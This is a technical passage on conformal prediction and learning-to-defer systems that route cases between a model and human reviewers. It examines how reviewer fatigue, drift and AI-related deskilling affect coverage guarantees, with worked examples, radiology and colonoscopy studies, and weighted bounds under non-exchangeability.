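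Suppose the set is {melanoma, mole}. Two reviewers say mole, and each recognizes 70% of moles, which gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A third says melanoma and recognizes 90% of melanomas, which gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The product of the odds for mole is 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.4, which is less than 9. If the two who said mole rarely say mole when shown a melanoma, the system selects only the third reviewer and overrules the majority.

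When reviewers are right more than half the time on every label in the set, step 4 selects exactly those whose initial answer matched the provisional one, so the second round mostly consists of asking people to confirm their first answers. Because every reviewer has to look at every case, the algorithm is a way of weighing opinions and doesn't reduce anyone's workload.

Multiplying the odds assumes that reviewers err independently. If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, each has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying gives 16 to 1 when they agree. But if one always repeats the other's judgement, the real odds are still 4 to 1. Paat and Shen acknowledge that the assumption may fail because reviewers can influence one another.

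With five reviewers on CIFAR10-H, the algorithm was right on 98.1% to 98.5% of photographs, depending on the network. A single reviewer was right on 95.2%, the networks alone on 92.7% to 96.3%, and the best earlier method for combining a model with several people on 97.2% to 97.9%. However, these tests simulate the final answers from confusion matrices estimated on real answers, which assumes that people choose among the labels in a set in the same proportions as they would without the set.

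The label sets did little to narrow down the possible labels. Paat and Shen set the error rate at 0.1% with 1,000 calibration cases, which makes the threshold the highest calibration score. With one of the networks, the average set held 3.75 of the ten labels. This rose to 5.9 with 3,000 calibration cases and an even lower error rate.

### A conformal set for the decision to defer

The conformal rejector of Fang and Nalisnick returns both "defer" and "do not defer" when it is uncertain whether the model or the reviewer is the better choice. An ordinary rejector would return only one of the two, so its output wouldn't show that uncertainty.

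Fang and Nalisnick first tested two responses to this uncertainty on CIFAR-10, using the one-vs-all loss: abstention, in which the system withholds its decision, and consensus between the model and the reviewer. Both improved on the standard method, and the later journal paper extends the result to other tasks, including hate speech. But some cases end without a decision, so a hospital would still need someone to handle them.

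### What reviewer drift leaves intact

Whether a label set contains the correct answer depends on the case, the model and the threshold, not on the reviewers. If every reviewer in the hospital began to guess, 90% label coverage would still hold, as long as the mix of cases stayed the same and the correct answers came from another source, such as a biopsy.

The accuracy of the whole system has no such protection. Under the segregativity rule, a wrong decision comes either from the model, when it answers alone and is wrong, or from a reviewer on a deferred case. Each of the model's errors is also a coverage miss, so they make up at most α of all cases. This gives

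overall error rate ≤ α + (share of cases deferred) × (reviewers' error rate on those cases).

With an α of 5% and 36% of cases deferred, the overall error rate is at most 8.6% if reviewers are wrong on 10% of the deferred cases. If their error rate rises to 30%, the bound rises to 15.8%, of which errors on deferred cases account for 10.8 points. Coverage stays at 95% in both cases, so a hospital that monitored only coverage would not notice the increase in reviewer errors.

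Reviewer drift can break the guarantee for Fang and Nalisnick's sets. Whether deferring was the right call depends on whether the reviewer was right, so the calibration cases record the reviewer's past behaviour along with the model's. The same is true of reviewer sets, so drift can break their guarantee too. For label sets, drift only lowers an accuracy that was never guaranteed.

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes an intermediate method, which trains a deferral policy first and then calibrates label sets only on the cases that the policy leaves with the model. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, deferring 20% of cases shrank the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The coverage guarantee survives reviewer drift as long as the policy stays fixed. If the hospital retrains the policy to keep up with its reviewers,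 a different mix of cases stays with the model, and the old threshold no longer guarantees coverage. Recomputing the threshold requires only held-out cases with known answers.

### Does label-set routing adapt to changing reviewers?

Bary and colleagues describe their method as "plug-and-play" and contrast it with learned deferral, which typically needs retraining when reviewers join, leave or drift. The claim holds up well for reviewers joining and leaving. Removing a reviewer takes no new data, and adding one takes an assessment set, which was 140 cases in the skin-lesion experiments and 800 on CIFAR10-H. The other 700 answers per reviewer in the table were used to choose α and the type of score.

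Drift is harder to handle because nobody announces it. Suppose reviewer B in the earlier example becomes less careful and is now right on only 70% of the melanomas and moles that B labels as one or the other, while A stays at 80%. B's record still shows 30 out of 32, so the system keeps sending B these lesions. If the hospital adds new assessment cases to the old ones, B's score would be expected to fall below A's only after about 44 more qualifying cases. If it discards the old cases, the score responds faster but is noisier, since a score based on 32 cases has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

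The method requires assessment cases that are exchangeable with the new ones, and a reviewer's drift violates that condition. Bary and colleagues leave changing performance to future work. Their design can be updated with fresh assessment cases, without retraining a network, but it doesn't show when an update is due. Reassessing ten reviewers every month on 140 cases each would take 1,400 answers a month.

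The threshold for deferring to a reviewer can also go out of date. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds for deferral from label sets, the cost of a review and the human error rate. For example, if a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 5, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth asking when the model's chance of error is above 15%. If the reviewer's error rate rises to 25%, the break-even point moves to 30%. A hospital that kept the old threshold would then lose, on average, by deferring cases where the model's chance of error is between 15% and 30%.

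### Do label sets help the people who decide?

A label set can keep its coverage and still be of little use to a reviewer. Jessica's post discusses objections by Ben Recht, who argues that marginal coverage is often unhelpful because a decision concerns one particular case. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes the related argument that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because a prediction is almost never the end goal.

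*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati et al., 2024) gives an example in which the conformal set is the wrong one to show. A model correctly puts the chances of three answers at 40%, 35% and 25%. When the 40% answer is correct, the reviewer guesses blindly among the options. When either of the others is correct, the reviewer picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the 40% answer. The reviewer is right 49% of the time when offered all three answers, but 60% of the time when offered only the two less likely ones, because the reviewer never confuses those two. Conformal sets with the usual scores add answers in order of probability, so they can't contain those two without the 40% answer.

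The better set contains the correct answer only 60% of the time, so raising the reviewer's accuracy here means accepting lower coverage. With this set, the reviewer is also certain to err whenever the most likely answer is correct, which would be unacceptable if that answer were melanoma. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is computationally intractable in general. They offer a faster algorithm whose sets are at least as good as the conformal ones by its own estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. That estimate comes from a confusion matrix, so it could also go out of date.

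*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) answers the objection with experiments on 450 people across three labelling tasks. Some people saw conformal sets, some saw a fixed number of the model's top answers, and some had no help. Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than the fixed lists on all three tasks, with medium effect sizes. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, so coverage doesn't explain the advantage. But conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size indicated how uncertain the model was.

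The case for sets is weaker when they are compared with the model's single best answer. Babbar and colleagues had 30 people label 18 photographs with either the top answer or a conformal set, and both groups were right 76% of the time. The people who saw sets trusted the model more, rating it 8.0 out of 10 compared with 5.9. In a second study with 60 people, smaller sets combined with deferral raised accuracy from 67% to 76%. That comparison favours deferral, because the ordinary sets lacked the correct answer for all three of the 15 photographs that were deferred. People who saw those sets gave a wrong answer from the set 93% of the time.

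Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) report a large study with photographs in 16 categories in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. People did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could answer outside it. De Toni and colleagues explain that people who could answer outside the set gave more wrong answers when it contained the correct answer than right answers when it did not.

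Requiring an answer from the set also limits the damage a drifting reviewer can do. A reviewer who guesses among seven diagnoses is right 14% of the time, which rises to 50% if the set narrows the choice to two diagnoses, one of which is correct. The studies with human participants tested one person at a time on everyday labelling tasks, so they don't show how much of this benefit would carry over to specialists a system has picked for the case.

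## How reviewers' accuracy changes over time

A reviewer drifts when their answer to the same kind of case depends on when they see it. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) write P_t(m | x) for the probability that the reviewer gives answer m to case x at time t, where t might be the case's position in a working day. Drift means that these probabilities change with t while the task stays fixed, so the probability that each answer is correct, given x, does not change.

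A rejector needs the reviewer's chance of being right, P_t(m = y | x), where m is the reviewer's answer and y is the correct one. This chance can stay the same while the reviewer's mistakes change. Suppose a reviewer recognizes 80% of melanomas and used to call the rest moles, but now calls them keratoses. The reviewer is right as often as before, which is all that matters for a reviewer set. But the segregativity rule ignores answers outside the label set. For the set {melanoma, mole}, it would now leave out the keratosis answers, and the reviewer's measured accuracy on melanomas would rise from 80% to 100%.

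Drift in this sense can come from changes outside the reviewer. If a hospital stops attaching patient histories to its photographs, a doctor's accuracy on a given photograph may fall even though the doctor's skill has not changed.

Other changes can raise the number of errors without any drift:

- *Covariate shift.* A reviewer is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If the share of easy cases drops from 80% to 40%, the reviewer's overall accuracy drops from 84% to 72%.
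- *A change in the correct answers.* Dermatologists redraw the line between an unusual mole and an early melanoma. A reviewer who answers exactly as before is now wrong more often.
- *A change in the pool.* The experienced dermatologist goes on leave and a trainee takes over.

To separate drift from these, a study has to follow the same reviewers over time on comparable cases with known answers, and few field studies do all of this.

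### Fatigue and the time of day

One of the largest reported swings in accuracy is in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), which analysed test readings by 197 radiologists at conference workshops. Each test set held 40 normal mammograms and 20 with cancer. Specificity, the share of normal mammograms the radiologist cleared, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon, a difference of four or five false alarms per test set. It was 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and 73.95% after 4 p.m. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologist caught, did not vary significantly.

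Mou and colleagues cite the morning drop to show how much a reviewer's accuracy can vary, but it is poor evidence of fatigue. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), the researchers who reported the drop ruled out fatigue because two-hour sessions are much shorter than a full working day. They suggested instead that radiologists become quicker to suspect cancer late in the morning. A conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), reports 197 assessments in total, so each radiologist probably read at only one time of day. If so, the 11-point gap is between different radiologists. The analysis adjusts for experience and specialist training, but those who read earlier may have differed from the others in other ways.

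A better design tests the same people twice. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review article, describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 40 radiologists and residents (doctors in specialist training) looked for fractures in 60 cases, before and after a day of ordinary work. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random case with a fracture more suspicious than a random case without one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This measure doesn't depend on how readily a reader reports a fracture, so the readers had become slightly worse at telling the cases apart.

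The largest dataset on the working week measures how much supervisors edited reports, which is not the same as accuracy. Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues at University Hospital Basel compared 117,402 reports by radiology residents with the final versions corrected by staff radiologists. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 when two texts are identical and falls as the supervisor changes more words, according to RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*. On Fridays it fell from 0.85 at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m. It also fell during day shifts in general, with partial recoveries after lunch. But the measure cannot separate corrections of real errors from rewording of reports that had the right diagnosis. It also depends on the supervisors, whose editing may itself change over the working week.

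Studies that count errors suggest that work schedules affect accuracy. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* covers 10,090 body scans read by 32 fellows, who are radiologists in advanced training. Errors that affected a patient's care rose from 1.1% of scans in the morning to 3.7% after midnight, though only 69% of the fellows did worse at night. *Errors in Radiology* describes a study in which residents made 29% of their errors in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts, compared with 17% if errors were spread evenly. By contrast, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that supervisors corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. That hospital gives its junior radiologists 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and they wrote about 20 reports an hour at night compared with 26 by day. All of these studies are observational,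 and patients scanned at night differ from those scanned by day.

This fatigue builds up over hours, eases after a break and returns the next day. It affects some people more than others. Because the pattern repeats daily, calibration cases from every hour of the day can represent it.

Lapses of attention are less predictable. Mou and colleagues looked for them among the 2,571 CIFAR10-H annotators, using the order in which each person labelled the photographs. Eighteen annotators lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second hundred photographs, and nine of these had passed the dataset's attention checks. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Another briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and then recovered fully. Other people labelled the same photographs accurately, so harder photographs don't explain the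 drops.

These annotators are under 1% of the total, and Mou and colleagues picked them because their accuracy dropped. An annotator with a constant accuracy of 90% has about a 0.7% chance of losing more than 10 points by luck, so a few of the smaller drops may be noise. The sharp collapses are not noise, and they show that a reviewer's accuracy can change within minutes, at a time that differs from other reviewers' and can't be predicted from a schedule.

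### Shifts in the threshold for an alarm

A reviewer can also change how much evidence they need before calling a case suspicious. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. At the start of a session, the experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. By the 200th woman without a break of at least 20 minutes, they recalled 3.24%, and the time they spent on each woman had fallen from 74 seconds to 55. They found just as many cancers, so the drop in recalls came from fewer false alarms.

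The order of the cases doesn't explain this. Two experts read every woman's mammograms, and in one arm of the original trial they went through each batch in opposite directions, yet both recalled fewer women as they went on. The pattern also held when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, so it is unlikely to have arisen because quick, confident readers chose longer sessions. However, the experts chose when to rest, and people who cannot stop when they tire may do worse.

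In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance...?*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found the same fall in alarms across 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists, but the radiologists also missed more cancers. Between the 10th and the 150th position in a batch, specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9% while sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. Per 1,000 readings, that is about 11 fewer false alarms and 0.3 fewer cancers found.

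The Norwegian loss is less certain than the gain, because the rise in missed cancers was not statistically significant and the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist caught it. Staff may also have pointed out suspicious cases for early reading, which would leave fewer obvious cancers later in the batch. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three positions from their main analysis for this reason.

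The results of both studies are consistent with a threshold that rises during a session and partly resets after a break. In England, the recall rate started at about 5% after a night's rest but only 4.7% after breaks as short as 20 minutes. A rising threshold improves a reader's chance of being right on normal cases and can reduce it on cancers. Since fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, the reader's overall accuracy rises even if the reader misses more cancers. A reviewer set calibrated on records of who was right would reflect only the improvement.

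The threshold doesn't move in the same direction everywhere. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that 26 radiologists gave prostate scans more suspicious scores later in the day. Scores rose by 0.005 points an hour, or 0.05 points over ten hours, on a five-point scale. Without confirmed diagnoses, the study couldn't measure accuracy. The Hospitalist and RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describe a study of 97,671 screening mammograms in which the odds of recall rose with every hour of the day. The English result concerns time since the last break, not time of day, so both results can be true.

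### Practice and feedback

Beginners improve with practice, quickly at first. The evidence for this is good in colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which trainees found more adenomas after about 140 supervised procedures, and another in which trainees' detection rate stayed level after the first 300.

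Among established reviewers, more practice may add little. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. Neither years of experience nor the number of mammograms read each year was significantly related to accuracy. Radiologists who received feedback on their results had 37% higher odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman. But the study compared different people at one time, and those who seek feedback may already have been more careful.

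Practice improves reviewers' accuracy gradually, mostly among newcomers, and the gains last overnight. A pool with two trainees and eight veterans will therefore drift unevenly, and its reviewers' ranking can change even if nobody gets worse.

### Exposure to AI

A tool that helps reviewers may also change how they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, procedures were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).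 The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody knows how many of these patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so the fall in detection rates could be due to a change in the patients as well as in the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but had no record of why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

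Deskilling alone does not easily explain another result from the study. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate of 28.4%, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead propose that doctors who work with AI lose skill on unassisted procedures, and that randomized trials have therefore overstated the AI's benefit.

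The paper by Budzyń and colleagues drew several letters. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, in which a doctor accepts the AI's wrong suggestion, from skill reallocation, in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They argue that reallocation is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails, for example by having doctors regularly work with the AI off. In their reply, printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

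Later results are more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over three years could hide some loss of skill.

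Pedersen and colleagues' own trial had 13 Norwegian doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Their measure was the share of patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. This doesn't refute the Polish result, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI altogether by the last period, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI.

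Unlike fatigue or an individual lapse, an effect of this kind would start on a known date, reach every reviewer who uses the tool, and not disappear overnight. How quickly it develops is unknown, because Budzyń and colleagues compared only two three-month averages. It would also vary between reviewers. Most of the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas afterwards, but four found more, and in Norway three of the six experienced doctors improved and three got worse. With so few procedures for each doctor, much of this variation may be chance.

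### Approval rates

The English mammography readers cleared a growing share of women during each session, and this made them more accurate. Similarly, if people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) approve more of the agents' proposed actions as they gain experience, they have not necessarily stopped checking.

Approval rates alone can't show whether a reviewer's accuracy has changed. Suppose a person approves 90% of an agent's actions in January and 97% in June. If the share of acceptable actions also rose from 90% to 97%, because the agent improved or the person learned to give it suitable tasks, the person could have judged every action correctly in both months. If only 90% were still acceptable in June, at least 7% of that month's actions were unacceptable but approved. To tell these cases apart, someone has to independently check a random sample of the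 actions, including those the person approved.

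## How much coverage is lost when reviewers change

Reviewer drift breaks exchangeability, but the guarantees for reviewer sets sometimes hold anyway. They can also fail badly even when no reviewer has become worse. To illustrate both, suppose two reviewers, A and B, work on cases that are all equally hard. During calibration, A is right 90% of the time and B 10%, independently of each other. The target miss rate is 10%, and the system asks only A.

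Only B is right on 1% of cases, so the set leaves out every correct reviewer and the loss is 1. Both reviewers are right on 9% of cases, and the set leaves out one of them, so the loss is 1/2. The miss rate is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, which is within the target.

### Fatigue that affects everyone equally

If both reviewers tire, and each correct answer becomes wrong with probability one third, A is right 60% of the time and B 6.7%. Only B is right on 2.7% of cases and both are right on 4%, so the miss rate is 2.7% plus half of 4%, or 4.7%. The miss rate has fallen even though the share of wrong decisions has risen from 10% to 40%.

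The same thing happens with any number of reviewers. If r reviewers would have been right about a case when fresh, and m of them are outside the set, the loss before fatigue is m/r. Fatigue then makes some of these r reviewers wrong at random, with each equally likely to err. If k of them are still right, every group of k is equally likely, so the expected share outside the set is still m/r. If none are still right, the loss is zero by definition. The expected loss is therefore m/r times the chance that at least one of them is still right, so it is at most m/r. This is true of every case, so the miss rate can't rise.

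The proof assumes that tired reviewers don't become right on cases they would otherwise get wrong, and that the set stays the same. The second assumption is realistic because the network computes its scores from the photograph and has no information about who is tired.

Much of the apparent improvement comes from counting cases as successes when no reviewer is right. The share of these cases rises from 9% to 37%, and if they counted as failures, the miss rate would rise from 14.5% to 42%. But conformal risk control requires the largest set to keep the loss within the target on every case, and under that definition even asking every reviewer would fail when none of them is right.

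### Uneven drift

Fatigue rarely affects all reviewers equally, and a trainee may improve while a veteran tires. Suppose reviewer A's accuracy falls to 60% and reviewer B's rises to 50%. If only B is right on 20% of cases and both are right on 30%, the miss rate is the 20% plus half of the 30%, or 35%.

| | A is right | B is right | Miss rate | Decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During calibration | 90% | 10% | 5.5% | 90% |
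| Both lose a third of their correct answers | 60% | 6.7% | 4.7% | 60% |
| Only A gets worse | 60% | 10% | 7.0% | 60% |
| Only B gets better | 90% | 50% | 27.5% | 90% |
| A gets worse and B gets better | 60% | 50% | 35.0% | 60% |

The miss rate depends on how the reviewers compare with one another, so it can be 4.7% or 35% with the same quality of decisions. When only B improves, the guarantee fails even though no reviewer has become worse and the decisions are as good as before. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a broken guarantee alone that its reviewers are tired.

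The naive statistic instead guarantees that the set contains every correct reviewer. Reviewers losing skill can't break this guarantee, even if the losses are uneven, because losing correct answers never adds a correct reviewer outside the set. Only improvement by reviewers outside the set can break it. In the example, the set contains every correct reviewer whenever B is wrong, which is 90% of the time at first and 50% after B improves.

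### A daily cycle

Some drift leaves the cases exchangeable. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a reviewer set contains every correct reviewer on 97% of morning cases and 83% of afternoon cases, and that half of all cases arrive in the afternoon. If the hospital draws its calibration cases at random from the same hours, a new case at a random hour is exchangeable with them, and average coverage is the promised 90% even though the reviewers drift every day.

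Coverage is still 83% for afternoon cases, and average coverage falls from 90% to 85.8% if their share of the total grows from half to 80%. Calibrating only on morning cases would make the threshold stricter, lowering morning coverage from 97% to 90% and afternoon coverage to below 83%.

### An upper limit on the loss

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove an upper limit on the coverage gap (promised coverage minus actual coverage) when drift breaks exchangeability. The limit uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the distance between the old and new distributions of right and wrong answers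 is 0.3.

The method gives each calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which the hospital must fix without looking at the data. The new case has a weight of 1. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases with scores at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If all weights equal 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

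Let d_i be the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with calibration case i and the new case swapped. Then

coverage gap ≤ (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

If the cases are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution, so every d_i is zero and there is no gap, whatever the weights.

The proof swaps the new case into a position chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Positions with scores above the weighted threshold hold at most 10% of the total weight, so the chosen position is one of them at most 10% of the time. Swapping the new case into position i changes the probability of any event by at most d_i. Averaging these changes over the random choice gives the limit.

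When the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. This makes the limit easy to calculate when the drift is steady.

Suppose a hospital has 500 independent calibration cases, and the distance from the new case grows by 0.0002 with each step into the past. For comparison, the English mammography readers' probability of recalling a woman fell by about 0.00007 with each woman they saw. The latest calibration case is at a distance of 0.0002 and the oldest at 0.1, so with equal weights the average distance is about 0.05. The coverage gap is at most twice that average, or 10 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%.

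### Giving recent cases more weight

The hospital can tighten the limit by giving recent cases more weight. If each case has 0.98 times the weight of the next one, a case's weight halves every 34 cases. The weighted average distance then falls to about 0.01, so the coverage gap is at most 2 points and the guarantee is about 88%.

This makes the threshold less stable. The weighted threshold is about as stable as one based on 99 equally weighted cases. This number is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The true coverage a hospital gets from a single calibration would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with 1.3 for 500 equally weighted cases. With ten reviewers, the 500 cases required 5,000 answers, but the weighted threshold is about as stable as one based on 990 answers from equally weighted cases.

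Weights that shrink faster give a smaller coverage gap, but the sets eventually become useless. If each weight is at most 0.9 times the next, the new case holds at least a tenth of the total weight. The calibration scores together then can't reach the required 90%, so the set contains every reviewer. Barber and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all calibration weights are zero and the coverage gap is also zero because the sets exclude no one.

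The 2-point figure also assumes that the new case comes right after the last calibration case. If the hospital stops calibrating and the drift continues, the limit 500 cases later is about 22 points with weights and 30 without. Weighting therefore keeps the limit low only if the hospital continues to collect calibration cases.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on ranges predicted for a numerical outcome, with a 90% coverage target and each data point weighted 0.99 times as much as the one after it. In a simulation of 2,000 points where the relation between inputs and outcome changed steadily, weighting raised coverage from 83.8% to 88.8% and made the ranges 15% wider. On real records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, it raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. When the simulated data didn't drift, coverage was 90.0% without weights and 90.7% with them, so unnecessary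 weighting did little harm.

Results improved when the researchers also gave recent points more weight in fitting the prediction model. Coverage in the drifting simulation reached 90.7%, and the ranges were narrower than with the original method. For reviewer sets, the equivalent would be to retrain the network's scores on recent answers.

### The same limit for the miss rate

The miss rate is an expected loss, so the limit on coverage doesn't apply to it directly. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the limit to any loss that never rises as the set grows. For losses between 0 and 1, their rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

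(w_1 L_1(λ) + … + w_n L_n(λ) + 1) / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1) ≤ α,

where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α plus the same weighted average of the distances d_i.

With 500 calibration cases and weights that shrink by a factor of 0.98 for each older case, the total weight is 50, including 1 for the new case. At a 10% target, the weighted losses can total at most 4, an average of 8.2%. Under the drift of 0.0002 per case, the miss rate is at most 12%. With equal weights, the average calibration loss can be as high as 9.8%, but the miss rate is guaranteed only to be at most 20%.

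Farinhas and colleagues tried their rule on simulated cases with up to ten correct labels each. The sets included every label whose estimated probability was above a common cut-off, and the loss was the share of correct labels left out. This has the same form as a reviewer set for ten reviewers, with labels in place of people. The target was 20%:

| Simulated data | Miss rate without weights | Miss rate with weights |
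|---|---|---|
| No drift | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two sudden changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Steady drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

The weights brought the average miss rate below the target under both kinds of drift. But the researchers also refitted the label probabilities at every step, using half of the past data, and calibrated on the other half. A hospital could do this only if all its reviewers kept answering a steady supply of cases with known answers. In the simulation with sudden changes, the miss rate also took some time to return to the target after each change, which the average doesn't show.

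### Why it is only an upper limit

Total variation distance measures every change, including harmless and helpful ones. In the example where both reviewers lose a third of their correct answers, the distance between the old and new records of who was right is 0.30. If the whole change happens after calibration, the miss rate can rise by at most 30 points, but it actually falls by 0.8 points. In the example where A gets worse and B gets better, the distance is 0.51. The same kind of change after calibration can then raise the miss rate by at most 51 points, and it actually rises by 29.5.

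Barber and colleagues also prove a limit on how far drift can push coverage above the target. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether drift will raise or lower coverage. A tighter version of the limit measures the distance between the scores rather than the full records, so it ignores changes that don't affect the scores. For example, this limit doesn't increase when a reviewer who used to mistake melanomas for moles starts mistaking them for keratoses.

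The limit on lost coverage can be very loose for a large pool. If ten reviewers drift separately, each at 0.0002 per case, the distances between their joint records can grow up to ten times as fast as for one reviewer. At that rate, even the weighted limit is about 20 percentage points, which lowers a 90% guarantee to 70%.

### Drift must have a known bound

The 0.0002 per case was an assumption, and the hospital has no simple way to check it. The hospital has only one case from each past moment, which gives little information about the distribution at that moment. Past drift also doesn't limit future drift. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the gap before acting, because the outcome of the new case is still unknown.

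Barber and colleagues argue that someone who expects gradual drift can use shrinking weights without knowing how fast the drift will be. Farinhas and colleagues reach the same kind of weights by balancing a small gap against evenly spread weights. But the hospital needs a bound on the drift's speed to know whether its guarantee is 88% or 60%.

Sudden changes are harder to handle. Suppose the reviewers changed abruptly k calibration cases ago and have been stable since. If each older case gets 0.98 times the weight of the next newer one, the coverage loss is at most 0.98 to the power k, which is 82 percentage points after ten cases, 13 after a hundred and 2 after two hundred. A brief lapse like that of one CIFAR10-H annotator would be over before this bound became useful.

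Newer methods have the same problem. For independent, drifting data, the guarantee in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) includes a similar sum of distances and starts from coverage of 1 − 2α, or 80% when the error rate α is set to 10%.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, agree that estimating total variation distance from samples is impractical. They instead use distances between score distributions, which are easy to compute. Their limit applies to the coverage gap averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1, though they also derive versions for a single rate. The simpler form requires new cases with known answers, which for reviewer sets would mean fresh records of who was right. The hospital could also use those records to recalibrate.

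### Correcting for a change in the cases

Reweighting can restore the full 90% coverage when only the mix of cases has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of case is now divided by how common it was during calibration.

Suppose easy cases have dropped from 80% to 40% of cases, and hard ones have risen from 20% to 60%. An easy case gets a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and a hard case gets 0.6/0.2, or 3. If the new case were mixed in with the calibration cases, exchangeability would make each case equally likely to be the new one. Here, each hard case is six times as likely to be the new one as each easy case. The rank argument still works if these unequal chances replace the equal ones.

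With 80 easy calibration cases weighted 0.5 each, 20 hard ones weighted 3 each, and a new hard case also weighted 3, the total weight is 103. At a 10% error rate, cases above the threshold may hold at most 10.3 of this, including the 3 for the new case. The remaining 7.3 is enough for two hard calibration cases and two easy ones. Ordinary split conformal prediction would allow nine calibration cases of either kind above the threshold. The shift reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 50.

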